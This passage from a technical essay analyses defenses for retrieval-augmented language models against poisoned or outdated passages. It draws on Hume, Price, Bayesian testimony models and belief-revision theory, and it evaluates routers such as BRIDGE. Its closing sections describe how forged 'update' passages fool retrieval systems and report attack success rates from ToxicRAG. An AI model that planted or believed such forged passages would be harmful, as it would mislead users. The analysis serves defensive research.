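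The count in step 6 is simple for a system that deletes text. If a system keeps a passage but overrules it at the end, the passage counts as rejected when it gives the correct answer and the final answer contradicts it. The report should also give the number of questions on which the defense rejected every correct passage, because losing the only correct passage usually does harm, while losing one of five may not. As in the TRIS test on recent events, the number of questions matters more than the number of passages.

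Marking passages takes the most work. A program can first search for the correct answer and its variants, and people can then read the passages the defense rejected and a sample of those it kept. Researchers also need to replace questions about recent events whenever they test a model with a later cutoff. But step 2 requires only one extra model call per question, and researchers could apply it to the old benchmarks immediately.

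### The uncertainty of 100 questions

If a system answers a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen questions correctly, the standard error of that share is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

A score of 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 points, so the usual 95% margin is about ±8 points. For a score of 40% on a group of 30 questions, the margin is about ±18 points. Zero successful attacks in 100 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of about 3%.

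Running the same questions again doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from testing so few of them. Si and colleagues report an error of ±1% across multiple runs, which describes how much the output varies between runs, not how the score would change with different questions. They report 81% for Astute RAG on Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B and no attack, while Zhou and colleagues report 75%. Two samples of 100 questions could easily differ by that much.

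Munir and colleagues tested another defense, RobustRAG, on HotpotQA under attack and measured 5% accuracy on 100 questions. When they ran the same setting again on 30 questions, accuracy was 53%, a difference too large for sampling error to explain. They report both figures, say they couldn't reconcile them, and base no claim on the 5% result.

Comparing two systems on the same questions gives more precision, because only the questions on which they differ carry information about the change. If a defense loses *b* answers that were correct without it and gains *c* that were wrong, the standard error of the change in accuracy is

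√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*.

In the invented 100-question test at the start, the defense lost 8 correct answers and gained 2, so accuracy fell from 80% to 74%. The margin of error on that six-point loss is about ±6 points because both scores come from the same questions; with separate samples, it would be about ±12. An exact test of 8 losses against 2 gains gives *p* ≈ 0.11, so the loss could be due to chance. An 80% chance of detecting a loss this size would require about 215 questions.

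The same data are much more informative when the questions are sorted by whether the model could answer them from memory. All 8 losses fall among the 40 questions it couldn't answer, and both gains fall among the other 60. Within the group of 40, the defense had no gains to offset its losses, which gives *p* ≈ 0.008.

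## When to believe surprising testimony

In the eighteenth century, David Hume and Richard Price, arguing about miracles, disagreed over when to believe a report that contradicts past experience. Their disagreement depends on a point of probability that also determines when a system should accept a passage that conflicts with its memory.

### Hume on miracles

In "Of Miracles", published in 1748, Hume argued roughly as follows:

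1. Experience is our only guide to matters of fact, so a wise person's belief is as strong as the past evidence for it.
2. We trust witnesses because experience has shown that they are usually right.
3. When a witness reports something rare, our experience of how seldom it happens counts against the report.
4. A miracle breaks a law of nature, and uniform experience supports such laws. The evidence against a miracle is therefore as strong as evidence from experience can be.
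5. Testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be even more miraculous.

If someone claims to have seen a dead man come back to life, Hume compares the chance that the witness is lying or mistaken with the chance that the event happened. His rule is to "always reject the greater miracle". A strict prior check follows a similar rule but uses the model's memory in place of the laws of nature.

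One of Hume's own examples shows that the rule can lead someone to reject a true report. An Indian prince refused to believe the first reports he heard of water freezing, and Hume thought the prince reasoned correctly. Millican (2024) points out in *Weighing Up Hume's "Of Miracles"* that the example suggests we should never accept testimony about surprising new phenomena. All of the prince's experience came from a warm climate, just as all of a model's training data comes from before its cutoff.

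### Price's reply

Price was a minister who published Thomas Bayes's essay on probability after Bayes died. Stigler (2018), in *Richard Price, the First Bayesian*, concludes that Price worked on the essay partly to refute Hume on miracles. Price argued openly against Hume in a 1767 dissertation, which Earman reprints in *Hume's Abject Failure* along with other early writings on testimony.

Price pointed out that we constantly believe reports of very improbable events, and are right to. Before a lottery, the odds against any particular result are enormous, yet an ordinary report of the result is enough to convince us. He also imagined a newspaper that prints mostly unusual news, such as a woman giving birth to triplets, and is right two times out of three. Suppose it carries nine such stories, each about an event rarer than a newspaper error. Hume's rule would reject all nine, although on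 average six are true.

The newspaper argument depends on Price's assumption that the newspaper is right two times out of three about unusual events. A good record on ordinary news wouldn't support the same conclusion. Similarly, a retrieval system should judge a website by how often the site is right when it contradicts the model, which may be very different from how often it is right overall.

### The lottery calculation

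Suppose a lottery has a million numbers, and a source that is right 99% of the time reports that number 718 won. In 100 million draws, 718 would win about 100 times, and the source would report about 99 of those wins correctly. It would also misreport about a million of the other draws. Whether to believe the report depends on how many of those errors name 718.

| How the source errs | True reports of 718 | False reports of 718 | Chance that a report of 718 is true |
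|---|---|---|---|
| Errors spread evenly over the wrong numbers | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| Every error names 718 | 99 | about 1,000,000 | about 0.01% |

The source is equally accurate overall in both cases, and 718 is equally unlikely to win. To write this as a formula, let *π* be the probability of the event before the report. Let *r* be the probability of receiving this particular report if the event happened, and *f* the probability of receiving it if the event did not happen. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the report is true is

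*πr* / [*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*].

If errors are spread evenly, *f* is about one in 100 million, much smaller than *π*, but if every error names 718, *f* is 1%, or 10,000 times *π*.

An attacker mainly raises *f*. Suppose the source's honest errors are evenly spread, but each draw also has a one-in-a-million chance of a forged report naming 718. In 100 million draws, that adds about 100 forgeries to the 99 true reports and one honest error, so the chance that a report of 718 is true falls from 99% to about 50%. If only the holder of ticket 718 has a reason to forge a result, reports of other numbers remain as credible as before.

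Price recognized that a witness's motive matters. In one of his examples, some people bet that a certain number will be drawn first, and someone then reports that it was. He thought they should doubt a person who knew about the bet but believe a stranger who didn't, because the stranger had no reason to name that number unless it had been drawn.

### Where Hume's rule works

Price went too far in claiming that whatever a witness reports is as likely to be true as the witness is reliable. He imagined someone drawing a ball in the dark from a heap of 99 white balls and one black one. A witness who is wrong one time in ten says that the ball was black. According to Price, the report is 90% likely to be true. But in 1,000 such draws, the witness would correctly report about 9 black balls and mistake about 99 white balls for black, so the report is only about 8% likely to be true. A lottery is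 different because a mistaken witness could name any of many wrong numbers, whereas a witness who misreports a white ball here can only say that it was black.

Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out this difference in an 1814 essay, which Earman also reprints. In Laplace's examples, the witness lies one time in ten.

| Report | What the witness says when lying | Chance that the report is true |
|---|---|---|
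| Number 79 came out of 1,000 | Any wrong number, with equal probability | 90% |
| Number 79 came out, and the witness has a stake in it | Number 79, in one lie out of nine | 7.5% |
| The only white ball among 1,000 came out | Always "white" | 0.9% |

Hume's rule gives the right answer in the last case. Millican describes a similar case, in which a test for a disease that affects one person in a million is right 99.9% of the time for both the sick and the healthy, yet only one positive result in 1,002 is correct. Millican credits Hume with recognizing that an event's rarity matters, but says Hume overlooked how many ways a report can be false. Under Millican's corrected rule, for testimony to make an unlikely event more likely than not, a false report of that same event must be less probable than the event itself.

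The corrected rule requires evidence about how false reports arise. Hume gave some in the second part of his essay, where he discussed people's love of wonders and their motives for religious fraud. For a news page about Apple, similar evidence includes who could profit from a forgery and who controls the website. The model's memory of Tim Cook helps estimate *π* but is almost no help in estimating *f*.

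The absence of other reports can also be evidence against a claim. If Apple had replaced its chief executive, thousands of pages would mention it, so finding only one makes the claim less likely. For a minor river, one page may be all that anyone has written, so the absence of others means much less.

### When a report changes trust in its source

The calculations so far treat the source's reliability as known. In practice, a surprising claim can also make us doubt the source. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), model both effects together. In a simple version, a source is reliable with probability *ρ*, and a reliable source always tells the truth. An unreliable source makes the claim with probability *a*, whether or not it is true. After one report, the probability that the claim is true is

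*π*[*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)*a*] / [*πρ* + (1 − *ρ*)*a*],

and the probability that the source is reliable is

*πρ* / [*πρ* + (1 − *ρ*)*a*].

Trust in the source falls if *π*, the probability that the claim is true, is smaller than *a*, the probability that an unreliable source would make it. In an ordinary lottery report, both are one in a million, so trust doesn't change.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that John Ternus heads Apple, that each source is 80% likely to be reliable, and that an unreliable source would name him 10% of the time. The table shows how the chance that he heads Apple changes as independent sources report his appointment.

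| Independent reports | Chance that the claim is true | Chance that the first source is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 80% |
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 94% | 92% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 97% |

The first report raises the probability of the claim but damages trust in the source, and the second report restores that trust. Two unreliable sources would both name Ternus only 1% of the time, so their agreement is hard to explain unless the claim is true. A check that judged each page alone, as TRIS does, would give each one only a 29% chance of being true and might delete all three, even though together they make the claim almost certain.

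Independent agreement has some value even if every unreliable source tells the same lie. With *a* = 1, one report raises the probability of the claim only to about 5%, but three raise it to 56%, because three independent sources would all be unreliable less than 1% of the time. If three sites copy one story, or one attacker controls them all, they count as a single source.

People tried to calculate the value of agreement between witnesses well before Bayes. According to an anonymous 1699 essay, possibly by George Hooper, if one witness gives five-sixths of certainty, two give 35/36. This is in effect the chance that at least one of the two is reliable, 1 − (1/6)². The rule doesn't account for how unlikely the claim was to begin with, so two witnesses to a miracle count as much as two witnesses to a ship's arrival.

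Erik Olsson's 2013 model of group discussion allows for sources that are systematically wrong, not just uninformative. Each message changes both what the listener believes and how reliable the listener thinks the source is. In this yes-or-no model, trust in the source falls whenever the listener thought the claim less than 50% likely. In Olsson's simulations, people who started with similar opinions came to trust each other more and adopted more extreve views. A retrieval system that adjusted trust this way could similarly lower its trust in a site that correctly contradicted outdated memory, and then give too little weight to the site's next correction.

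### Belief revision

Logicians have studied a related question without using probabilities: which old beliefs must someone give up to accept a new one consistently? The standard theory, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, *K*, that includes everything those sentences imply.

To revise *K* by a new sentence *p*, the theory first removes enough old beliefs that *K* no longer implies *p* is false, and then adds *p*:

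*K* \* *p* = (*K* ÷ ¬*p*) + *p*,

where ÷ means removal, ¬*p* means "not *p*" and + means addition. Suppose *K* contains "Tim Cook heads Apple" and "Apple has only one chief executive", and *p* is "John Ternus heads Apple". One of the old beliefs must go. Logic alone doesn't decide which, so the theory uses a ranking of how valuable each belief is. General rules usually rank above single facts, so the belief about Cook goes.

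AGM's basic requirements for revision include Success, under which *p* must be among the revised beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006, revised July 2026) calls Success the most controversial of these requirements, because a person may reasonably find some statements too implausible to accept. A retrieval system that satisfied Success would accept whatever it read last. If it read the true page about Ternus and then a forgery naming someone else, it would accept the forgery.

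Sven Ove Hansson and others developed alternatives that can refuse new information. These are called non-prioritized because they don't automatically give a new sentence priority over old ones.

| Method | Rule for a new sentence |
|---|---|
| Semi-revision | Add it, then restore consistency by giving up either the new sentence or some old ones |
| Screened revision | Reject it if it contradicts a protected core of beliefs |
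| Credibility-limited revision | Accept it only if it belongs to a set of credible sentences |
| Selective revision | Accept only part of what it says |

A strict prior check works like screened revision with every belief protected, so it rejects any retrieved claim that contradicts what the model already believes. It would be more sensible to protect beliefs about who founded Apple but not about who runs it, which can change. Astute RAG is closer to semi-revision because it combines the model's memory with the retrieved passages before choosing between them.

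Selective revision suggests an option that the defenses described so far don't use. If one page names Ternus and another names a different successor, both imply that Cook has left. A system could accept that he has left and wait for more evidence about who succeeded him. This would still be a mistake if both pages were forged, but the system would avoid choosing a name on weak evidence.

These methods keep beliefs consistent once someone has decided which sentences are credible or which beliefs to protect, but they don't provide a way to make that decision. For that, a system still needs evidence about sources, such as the probabilities in the Bayesian models.

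### Correcting a belief or following a change

Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992), in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, distinguish revising beliefs in light of new information about a world that has stayed the same from updating them because the world has changed. They argue that the AGM rules need drastic changes to describe updating.

The same sentence can justify different conclusions depending on whether it describes an existing situation or a change. Suppose a company has exactly one office open, in either Paris or Rome. If someone learns that the Paris office is open, the Rome office must be closed. But if the company has just made sure that Paris is open, without doing anything about Rome, the Rome office could be open or closed.

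The distinction removes the apparent contradiction in the Apple question, because "Cook headed Apple in January" and "Ternus heads Apple in October" can both be true. A prior check that compares undated statements treats an update as a revision, as if either the model or the passage must be wrong. Price similarly said that a miracle is different from past experience rather than contrary to it, since we learn from experience only what happened on other occasions.

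A model that allowed for change would be less certain of old facts. Suppose one chief executive in ten leaves each year. A model that was certain in January that Cook headed Apple should allow about a 7.5% chance that he had left by October. If Ternus was the successor in a fifth of those cases, the probability that Ternus heads Apple would be 1.5%. A page that is 1,000 times more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false would raise this to about 94%. If the model instead assumed that facts never change and gave Ternus a one-in-a-million chance, the same page would raise it to only 0.1%.

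When a passage contradicts a model's memory, the world may have changed, the model may always have been wrong, or the passage may be false. Systems often can't tell which of these is true. The 1994 conference paper *A Knowledge-Based Framework for Belief Change, Part II* found that Katsuno and Mendelzon's account of updating depends on strong assumptions that may limit its use in artificial intelligence.

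### Does testimony need independent support?

Philosophers also disagree about whether we need evidence that a source is reliable before we believe it. Reductionists, following Hume, say we do, and that this evidence must ultimately come from something other than testimony, such as our own observations. Their best argument is that people lie and make mistakes, often in ways that are hard to detect. Elizabeth Fricker argued in "Against Gullibility" (1994) that a listener who believes by default, without assessing the speaker, is gullible.

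Anti-reductionists say we are entitled to believe what we are told unless we have a reason to doubt it. C. A. J. Coady made the best-known case for this view in *Testimony* (1992). Nobody has checked more than a tiny fraction of what they have learned from others, and most attempts to check it rely on further testimony, such as maps and reference books. If we had to establish the reliability of testimony from our own observations, we would know very little.

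Price took the same side, arguing that a single conversation can convince us of a person's honesty even if we have never tested anything the person said. He added that we are more certain that Alexander the Great existed than that the sun will keep rising and setting for another year, although the first belief rests on testimony and the second on experience.

A reductionist retrieval system would accept a passage only with evidence that its source is reliable, while an anti-reductionist one would accept it unless there was good reason to doubt it. The reductionist default is safer on the open web, where anyone can publish, and the anti-reductionist default suits a hospital's approved protocols. Neither view settles whether a conflict with the model's memory is a good enough reason to doubt a passage.

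Dan Sperber and colleagues argued in "Epistemic Vigilance" (2010) that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation, because communication would not last if listeners were routinely misled. People assess the source's competence and good will, and whether the content fits what they already believe. When a claim conflicts with a belief, they can reject the claim if they distrust the source, or correct the belief if it is weakly held and the source is authoritative. If they are confident in both the source and the belief, they have to become less confident in one or the other.

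Most prior checks examine only content. Their prompts compare a passage with the model's answer but usually omit who published the passage, so the model can't use the source's trustworthiness as a reason to accept a surprising claim, the way people do.

### Where the comparison with a language model fails

The lottery calculation applies to models as well as people. Any system that receives a surprising report has to consider how likely that report would be if it were false, and copied reports give a model no more evidence than they give a person. Problems arise when a system uses the model's own statements as the probabilities in the calculation.

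The most serious problem is that a model's confidence may not match how often it is right. Suppose a report is 50 times more likely if a claim is true than if it is false. A model that gives the claim a 1% chance beforehand should raise this to 34% and still reject it. If the correct starting probability was 10%, the model should have reached 85% and accepted the claim. GPT-4o's overconfidence about drug doses in ClashEval suggests that errors of this size are realistic. Developers can adjust a model's confidence to match its record on past questions, but a record on settled facts is little help in estimating how often its answers have since gone out of date.

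Bayes' rule also requires a probability from before the report arrived. A system may count the passage twice if it asks for the model's own answer with the passage in view, as Context-Driven Decomposition does. Chen and colleagues, who designed that method, use AGM's vocabulary as a "conceptual scaffold" and do not claim that it describes what happens inside a language model.

That caution is justified, because a model's answers don't form a consistent set of beliefs like the one AGM assumes. Adding a date to a question, for example, can change which officeholder the model names.

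Most of what a model remembers about the world comes from other people's testimony. Hume could compare a witness's story with his own experience of nature, but a model that checks a news page against its memory is comparing new testimony with old. The new page usually has a publisher and a date, which a system can check. The model often can't identify where it learned the older claim, how many independent sources supported it, or when they were written.

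## Adjusting trust to the type of question

Some researchers propose that a system should decide whether to trust retrieved text or the model's prior knowledge based on the type of question. A router estimates whether the answer is likely to have changed. The system then uses retrieved text for facts that change, such as who runs Apple, and the model's prior knowledge for stable facts, such as who founded it.

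An invented example shows how much this could help. Of 1,000 questions, 800 have stable answers and 200 have answers that changed after the model's cutoff. The model knows 72% of the stable answers and none of the changed ones. As in the earlier examples, retrieval is 80% accurate without an attack, and attacks on retrieved text succeed 90% of the time. The imperfect router wrongly sends 10% of the changed questions to memory and 20% of the stable ones to retrieval.

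| System | Correct, no attack | Correct, every question attacked | Break-even attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust all retrieved text | 800 | 80 | – |
| Answer everything from memory | 576 | 576 | 31% |
| Perfect router | 736 | 592 | 11% |
| Imperfect router | 733 | 488 | 14% |

Without an attack, the imperfect router does almost as well as the perfect one, because sending a stable question to retrieval then does no harm. Neither router matches plain retrieval in this case, since the model doesn't know the answer to every stable question. The break-even rates also assume that attackers don't favor questions whose answers change, though they would have good reason to do so against a system like this.

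### How well can a system classify questions?

FreshQA, a set of 600 questions that Vu and colleagues published in 2024, used an early four-class scheme. The answers to never-changing questions stay the same, those to slow-changing questions typically change over several years, and those to fast-changing questions typically change within a year. The fourth class contains questions with a false premise, which the system needs to correct whichever source it relies on.

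Later classifiers often merge the two changing classes. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, trained a small model called EG-E5 to label questions as stable or changing. Most of their 4,757 questions came from users of a chat assistant, and trained linguists wrote the labels. On a held-out test in seven languages, EG-E5 had an average F1 score of 0.906, compared with 0.637 for random guessing. F1 combines the share of questions put in a class that belong there with the share of that class's questions that the model finds, and a perfect score is 1. With ten examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.875 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.807.

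EG-E5's errors were mostly the safer kind for handling true updates, because it classified stable questions as changing about twice as often as it classified changing questions as stable. It misclassified some superlatives, labeling the most popular social network as a fixed fact and the oldest currency as a changing one. It also classified the number of books Stephen King has written as fixed, although he is still writing. Classifying such a question correctly requires information about whether the person has died, which can itself be out of date.

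The score may be somewhat too high. The original questions were mostly about changing facts, so the researchers added 1,449 generated questions about stable facts. A classifier could learn to recognize the style of the generated questions instead of the stability of the facts.

Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026), in *How often do Answers Change?*, sorted questions into twelve classes by how often their answers change, from "within an hour" to "never". They tested six open-weight models on 4,031 questions. The most accurate, Gemma 3 27B, chose the exact class for 52.05% of the questions and came within one class for 78.91%. The labels are uncertain because Llama 3.3 70B assigned them. They matched the majority view of human annotators on 76% of a sample of 240 questions.

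More classes would allow a system to reduce its trust in memory gradually. Suppose an answer was right at the cutoff, nine months ago, and that changes are equally likely at any time. If *τ* is the average number of years between changes, the chance that the answer still holds is

*e*^(−0.75/*τ*).

| Average time between changes | Chance that the old answer still holds |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 5% |
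| 1 year | 47% |
| 4 years | 83% |
| 20 years | 96% |

Confusing "a year" with "a few years" would matter a lot here, but confusing "an hour" with "a few hours" would make no difference, since the old answer is certainly out of date either way. Accuracy within one class, which counts both mistakes as correct because the classes are neighbors, is therefore a poor guide to how well such a router would work.

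How often an answer changes can vary over time. Piryani and colleagues give "Who is the CEO of Twitter?" as an example of a question whose answer changes at a low and steady rate, yet Twitter had four chief executives between November 2021 and June 2023. The same question about Apple had had one answer for nearly fifteen years when the company announced a successor and a date. Anyone who read the announcement knew when the answer would change, but a model trained only on earlier text would still predict that it would last for years.

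Supplying the relevant news doesn't reliably solve this. The researchers gave Gemma the same question with two different contexts, each with a different correct class. It chose correctly 46.7% of the time with one context and 45.1% with the other, but it got both right only 14.8% of the time. If its successes in the two contexts had been unrelated, that figure would have been about 21%. Gemma seems to have kept the same estimate too often when the context changed.

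### Stable facts that the model doesn't know

Even when the answer to a question is stable, a model can rely on memory only if it has learned that answer. Pletenev and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions that their classifier labeled stable. On Natural Questions it scored 40% from memory and 66% when given the right passage. On HotpotQA the scores were 37% and 75%. A router that sent all of these questions to memory would lose most of what retrieval adds. Larger and newer models can answer more questions from memory, but the earlier results on rare entities suggest that this reduces the problem without eliminating it.

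The same researchers tested whether the classifier's estimate of stability could predict which answers Llama would get right. Used alone, it did no better than guessing on any of six question sets. Few questions in those sets have answers that change, so the estimate had little chance to help, but it couldn't separate the questions about stable facts that Llama answered correctly from those it got wrong.

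Some questions also contain no sign that their answers are recent, such as Dai and colleagues' question about the iPhone 16's processor. Its answer will never change, so a classifier based on FreshQA's classes should label the question stable, but a model trained before the phone's release can't have learned the answer. A model trained well after the release can probably answer from memory.

The router therefore has to estimate whether the answer was settled before a particular model's cutoff and whether that model learned it. Words such as "current" and "latest" help with only part of this. A list of product releases and recent events could help with the rest, though someone would have to keep it up to date. The model's own uncertainty is a weak substitute. Across eleven open-weight models, Pletenev and colleagues found correlations of only 0.17 to 0.35 between uncertainty and whether a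 question's answer changes.

### BRIDGE

The most detailed proposal is Dai and colleagues' BRIDGE (Biased Retrieval and Generation Evaluation), which they developed with their multiple-choice question set, the Trustworthiness Response Dataset (TRD). Both the model's knowledge and the retrieved text are right for 4,778 of the questions, only the model's knowledge is right for 10,639, only the retrieved text for 10,499, and neither for 10,350.

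BRIDGE handles a question as follows:

1. A component called the allocator reads the question and sets two weights, *r* for retrieved text and *g* for the model's knowledge. Each is between 10% and 90%, and together they make 100%.
2. The model writes ten sub-questions meant to have the same answer as the original. The system sends a share *r* of them to the retriever and has the model answer a share *g* from memory.
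3. A scorer compares the resulting texts and gives each comparison a match score, where 1 means a close match. It combines word overlap with two measures of similarity in meaning.
4. If the model's knowledge and the retrieved text match closely, the system uses all of it. Otherwise it calculates how far to trust each source and follows one of them, searches again or refuses to answer.

There are four match scores. *S*₂ compares the model's answers to the sub-questions with its original statement from memory, and *S*₃ compares the newly retrieved passages with the passages the system started with. They measure how consistent each source is with itself. *S*₁ and *S*₄ measure agreement between the two sources. The system treats the sources as agreeing if

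*S*₁ + *S*₄ > (1 − *S*₁) + (1 − *S*₄),

which is the same as *S*₁ + *S*₄ > 1. If they conflict, it calculates

*T*(retrieved) = *r*[*S*₃ + (1 − *S*₂)]

*T*(memory) = *g*[*S*₂ + (1 − *S*₃)].

If memory has the higher trust score, the system answers from memory when that score is above 0.5 and refuses otherwise. If retrieved text scores at least as high as memory, the system answers from the text when its score is 1.1 or above and refuses when it is below 0.5. Between those values, it writes new sub-questions and tries again up to three times before refusing. Dai and colleagues chose the thresholds on a validation set and set a higher one for retrieved text because search results are noisy.

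Suppose a true update conflicts with the model's memory, the model's answers are inconsistent (match score *S*₂ = 0.3), and the retrieved passages agree well (*S*₃ = 0.8). The outcome still depends on the allocator.

| *r* | *g* | Trust in retrieved text | Trust in memory | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.1 | Follows the retrieved text |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | Tries again, then may refuse |
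| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Refuses |

If the allocator misclassifies the question as one about a stable fact and sets *r* to 0.2, the system loses the update, even though everything else about the evidence is the same. It doesn't give the outdated answer, which is some protection, but it gives the user no answer even though it had found the right one.

A correct allocation isn't always enough either. If the two sources are equally consistent (*S*₂ = *S*₃), trust in retrieved text equals *r* and can't reach 1.1. Even at the highest weight, *r* = 0.9, *S*₃ must exceed *S*₂ by about 0.22. A model that answers "Tim Cook" to every version of the Apple question would have a high *S*₂. The system could then fail to follow ten agreeing reports about John Ternus, because consistency counts as evidence for memory even when the model is repeating one outdated fact.

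The match scores can also miss a conflict. Two paragraphs about Apple's leadership that differ only in the name of the chief executive are similar in wording and meaning, so the system may treat them as agreeing. This may explain why BRIDGE, with GPT-3.5-turbo, made the most strategy errors where only the model's knowledge was right, usually by treating both sources as right. This mistake seldom hurt accuracy, because the model still had the correct text in its prompt.

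### What the allocator adds

Dai and colleagues removed parts of BRIDGE to measure how much each contributed. The table shows accuracy with GPT-3.5-turbo, using an allocator they trained by reinforcement learning. In the last column, the correct response is to refuse.

| Version | Both right | Only memory right | Only retrieved text right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full BRIDGE | 94.74% | 99.24% | 75.35% | 50.79% |
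| Without the allocator | 71.43% | 74.83% | 8.21% | 77.44% |
| Without the trust scores and thresholds | 98.25% | 96.21% | 78.87% | 7.94% |

Without the allocator, accuracy fell from 75.35% to 8.21% on the questions where only the retrieved text was right, which include the true updates. With the Qwen 72B model, it fell from 90.91% to 7.80%.

The published formulas don't explain this collapse. The researchers removed the allocator by setting both weights to 100%. Trust in retrieved text is then 1 + *S*₃ − *S*₂, so the system should follow retrieved text whenever *S*₃ exceeds *S*₂ by 0.1. The full system requires a larger gap, of 0.22 or more. If the match scores had stayed the same, removing the allocator would have made the system follow retrieved text more often, not less.

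The match scores probably did change, because the weights also control how many sub-questions each source receives. On a question about a changing fact, the full system might have the model answer two sub-questions from memory, while the version without an allocator has it answer all ten. The experiment therefore shows that BRIDGE as built depends on its allocator, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from recognizing the type of question. A better comparison would use fixed weights of 50% each or shuffle the allocator's weights among questions.

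The allocator could also have learned to tell the datasets apart by their style instead of learning to recognize stable questions. All of TRD's stable questions come from Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches. Its changing questions were either taken from TAQA, which was generated from Wikipedia tables, or written by GPT-4-turbo from Wikidata facts. The allocator's training labels follow the same division.

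Dai and colleagues say the wording is very similar across the dataset. They compare "who won first season of america's got talent", a stable question, with "who is the screenwriter of amelia's children", which is about a new film, and those two are hard to tell apart by style. But both of their printed examples of replaced facts contain the words "most recent", which is an easy clue. The stable label is also sometimes wrong. Using their classifier, Pletenev and colleagues estimate that 18% of Natural Questions items have answers that change. One of their examples asks for India's current environment minister.

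Tests on other question sets partly support the allocator. With GPT-3.5-turbo, BRIDGE scored 78.48% on recent news from RealTimeQA and 72.16% on poisoned HotpotQA questions, about 6 and 28 points above the undefended system. Universal self-consistency and opinion-based prompting each did well on only one of these sets. But RealTimeQA's questions come from news websites and HotpotQA's are based on Wikipedia, so the allocator could again be using style to choose which source to trust. A stronger test would draw both kinds of question from one source and match their wording, such as "Who founded Apple?" and "Who heads Apple?"

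The allocator's cutoff for what counts as recent is also fixed. Dai and colleagues trained it with examples built around a cutoff of February 2023. If it were paired with a model trained in 2026, it would use retrieval for many questions that the newer model could already answer, and it could not identify what that model didn't know.

### Telling true updates from false ones

The allocator reads only the question, so it can't distinguish a true update from a false one. About half of TRD's changing questions come with a true passage and the rest with an altered one, and both groups call for a high *r*.

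Full BRIDGE still separated the two groups to some extent. It answered correctly on about 75% of the questions with true passages and incorrectly on about 49% of those with false ones, a gap of 26 points. Without the trust scores and thresholds, the figures were 79% and 92%. The useful information must therefore have come from a step after the allocator.

BRIDGE probably separated true updates from false ones more by corroborating them in the second round of retrieval than by using the type of question. That round searched a February 2025 copy of English Wikipedia to which the researchers had added some false text. A true passage would usually match the search results better than an altered one would.

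Some of the altered passages were also easy to reject. For a question about which country a stadium is in, the passage is about a Spanish television channel and mentions a "2021 Jerusalem regional election" because the researchers swapped in the wrong place name. A system could refuse that question simply because the passage doesn't answer it. Fake news written to deceive a system would be harder to detect.

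### Routing by detected conflict

A router can look for a contradiction between the passage and the model's answer instead of classifying the question. Chen and colleagues, who designed Context-Driven Decomposition, tested a selective version that does this. Gemini 2.5 Flash scores the contradiction from 0 to 1, and the system runs the full five-step check only if the score is above 0.7. Otherwise, it answers from the passage as usual.

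On the altered passages, this version sent 30% of the questions to the full check and scored 68.5%. Given the earlier scores for standard retrieval and the full check, choosing 30% of the questions at random would be expected to give

0.7 × 63.0% + 0.3 × 78.1% ≈ 67.5%.

The router did one point better than random selection. With 2,250 questions, the margin of error on its score is about two points, so the router may have added nothing. Chen and colleagues present it as an illustration rather than a demonstrated improvement. They chose the threshold by looking at 100 of the test questions and didn't try other values.

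The main reason to check selectively is to avoid harm to true passages, but the researchers didn't report a score on clean passages for this version. The full check lowered the score on clean passages by about 18 points, so checking a random 30% of them would lower it by about five. A good conflict detector would send fewer of them to the check and reduce the score less.

When a fact has changed, a conflict between the retrieved text and the model's memory is a poor reason to consult memory more closely. A genuine report about Ternus contradicts the model's answer, so the router would send it to the check most likely to reject it, while an old article about Cook would pass unchecked. The router might work better if it ran the check only when the text conflicts with memory and the question is about a stable fact that the model is known to answer well.

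### Retrieval from the wrong date

Using retrieval for questions whose answers change over time helps only if the retriever finds text from the right period. In *MRAG*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2024) tested this by rewording the time conditions in questions without changing the answers. For example, a passage saying that Boris Johnson became prime minister on July 24, 2019 answers a question about who was prime minister "as of 6 May 2021", even though it doesn't contain that date.

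After the rewording, the top-ranked passage contained the answer for 54.7% of one group of questions, down from 85.8%. The retrieval methods favored passages with exactly the same date as the question. The researchers' own method separates the subject of a question from its time condition, scores each passage on both, and multiplies the scores. Its top-ranked passage contained the answer 9.3 percentage points more often than that of the best existing method.

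That approach needs a date. A user who asks "Who heads Apple?" doesn't give one, so the system would have to add today's date before searching. Otherwise, a router could correctly favor retrieved text, but the search could return three old articles about Cook.

### Lies presented as updates

A router that relies on retrieved text for questions whose answers change leaves those questions open to attack. In the invented example at the start of this section, an attacker who targeted only the 200 changed questions would reduce even the perfect router's accuracy on them to 8%, the same as a system with no defense. The attacker can easily guess, without knowing how the router works, that questions about current officeholders, prices and records depend on retrieval.

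Classifying the question has one advantage over an exception like TRIS's for passages that describe a change: an attacker writes the passage but usually not the user's question. If a router had classified "Who founded Apple?" as stable, the system would answer from memory no matter how convincingly a planted page claimed that historians had revised the answer.

False passages presented as updates can be very effective when nothing checks them. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) reported in *ToxicRAG* that they succeeded on 61% to 91% of the target questions, depending on the question set and the model. The study used four small models and greatly reduced document collections, and it didn't test any defenses, so the rates don't carry over directly to working systems. Most of the target questions probably had stable answers, since they came from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO. A router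 might have protected the ones the models could answer from memory.

When the answer to a question can change, the text of a passage can't establish that an update is real, because a forger can include a date, a reason for the change and the name of an organization that supposedly confirmed it. An exemption for updates should therefore require evidence of origin that the passage's writer doesn't control. The system could check whether the page is on the website of the company it describes, whether news organizations have confirmed the update through their own reporting, and when a crawler first collected the page.

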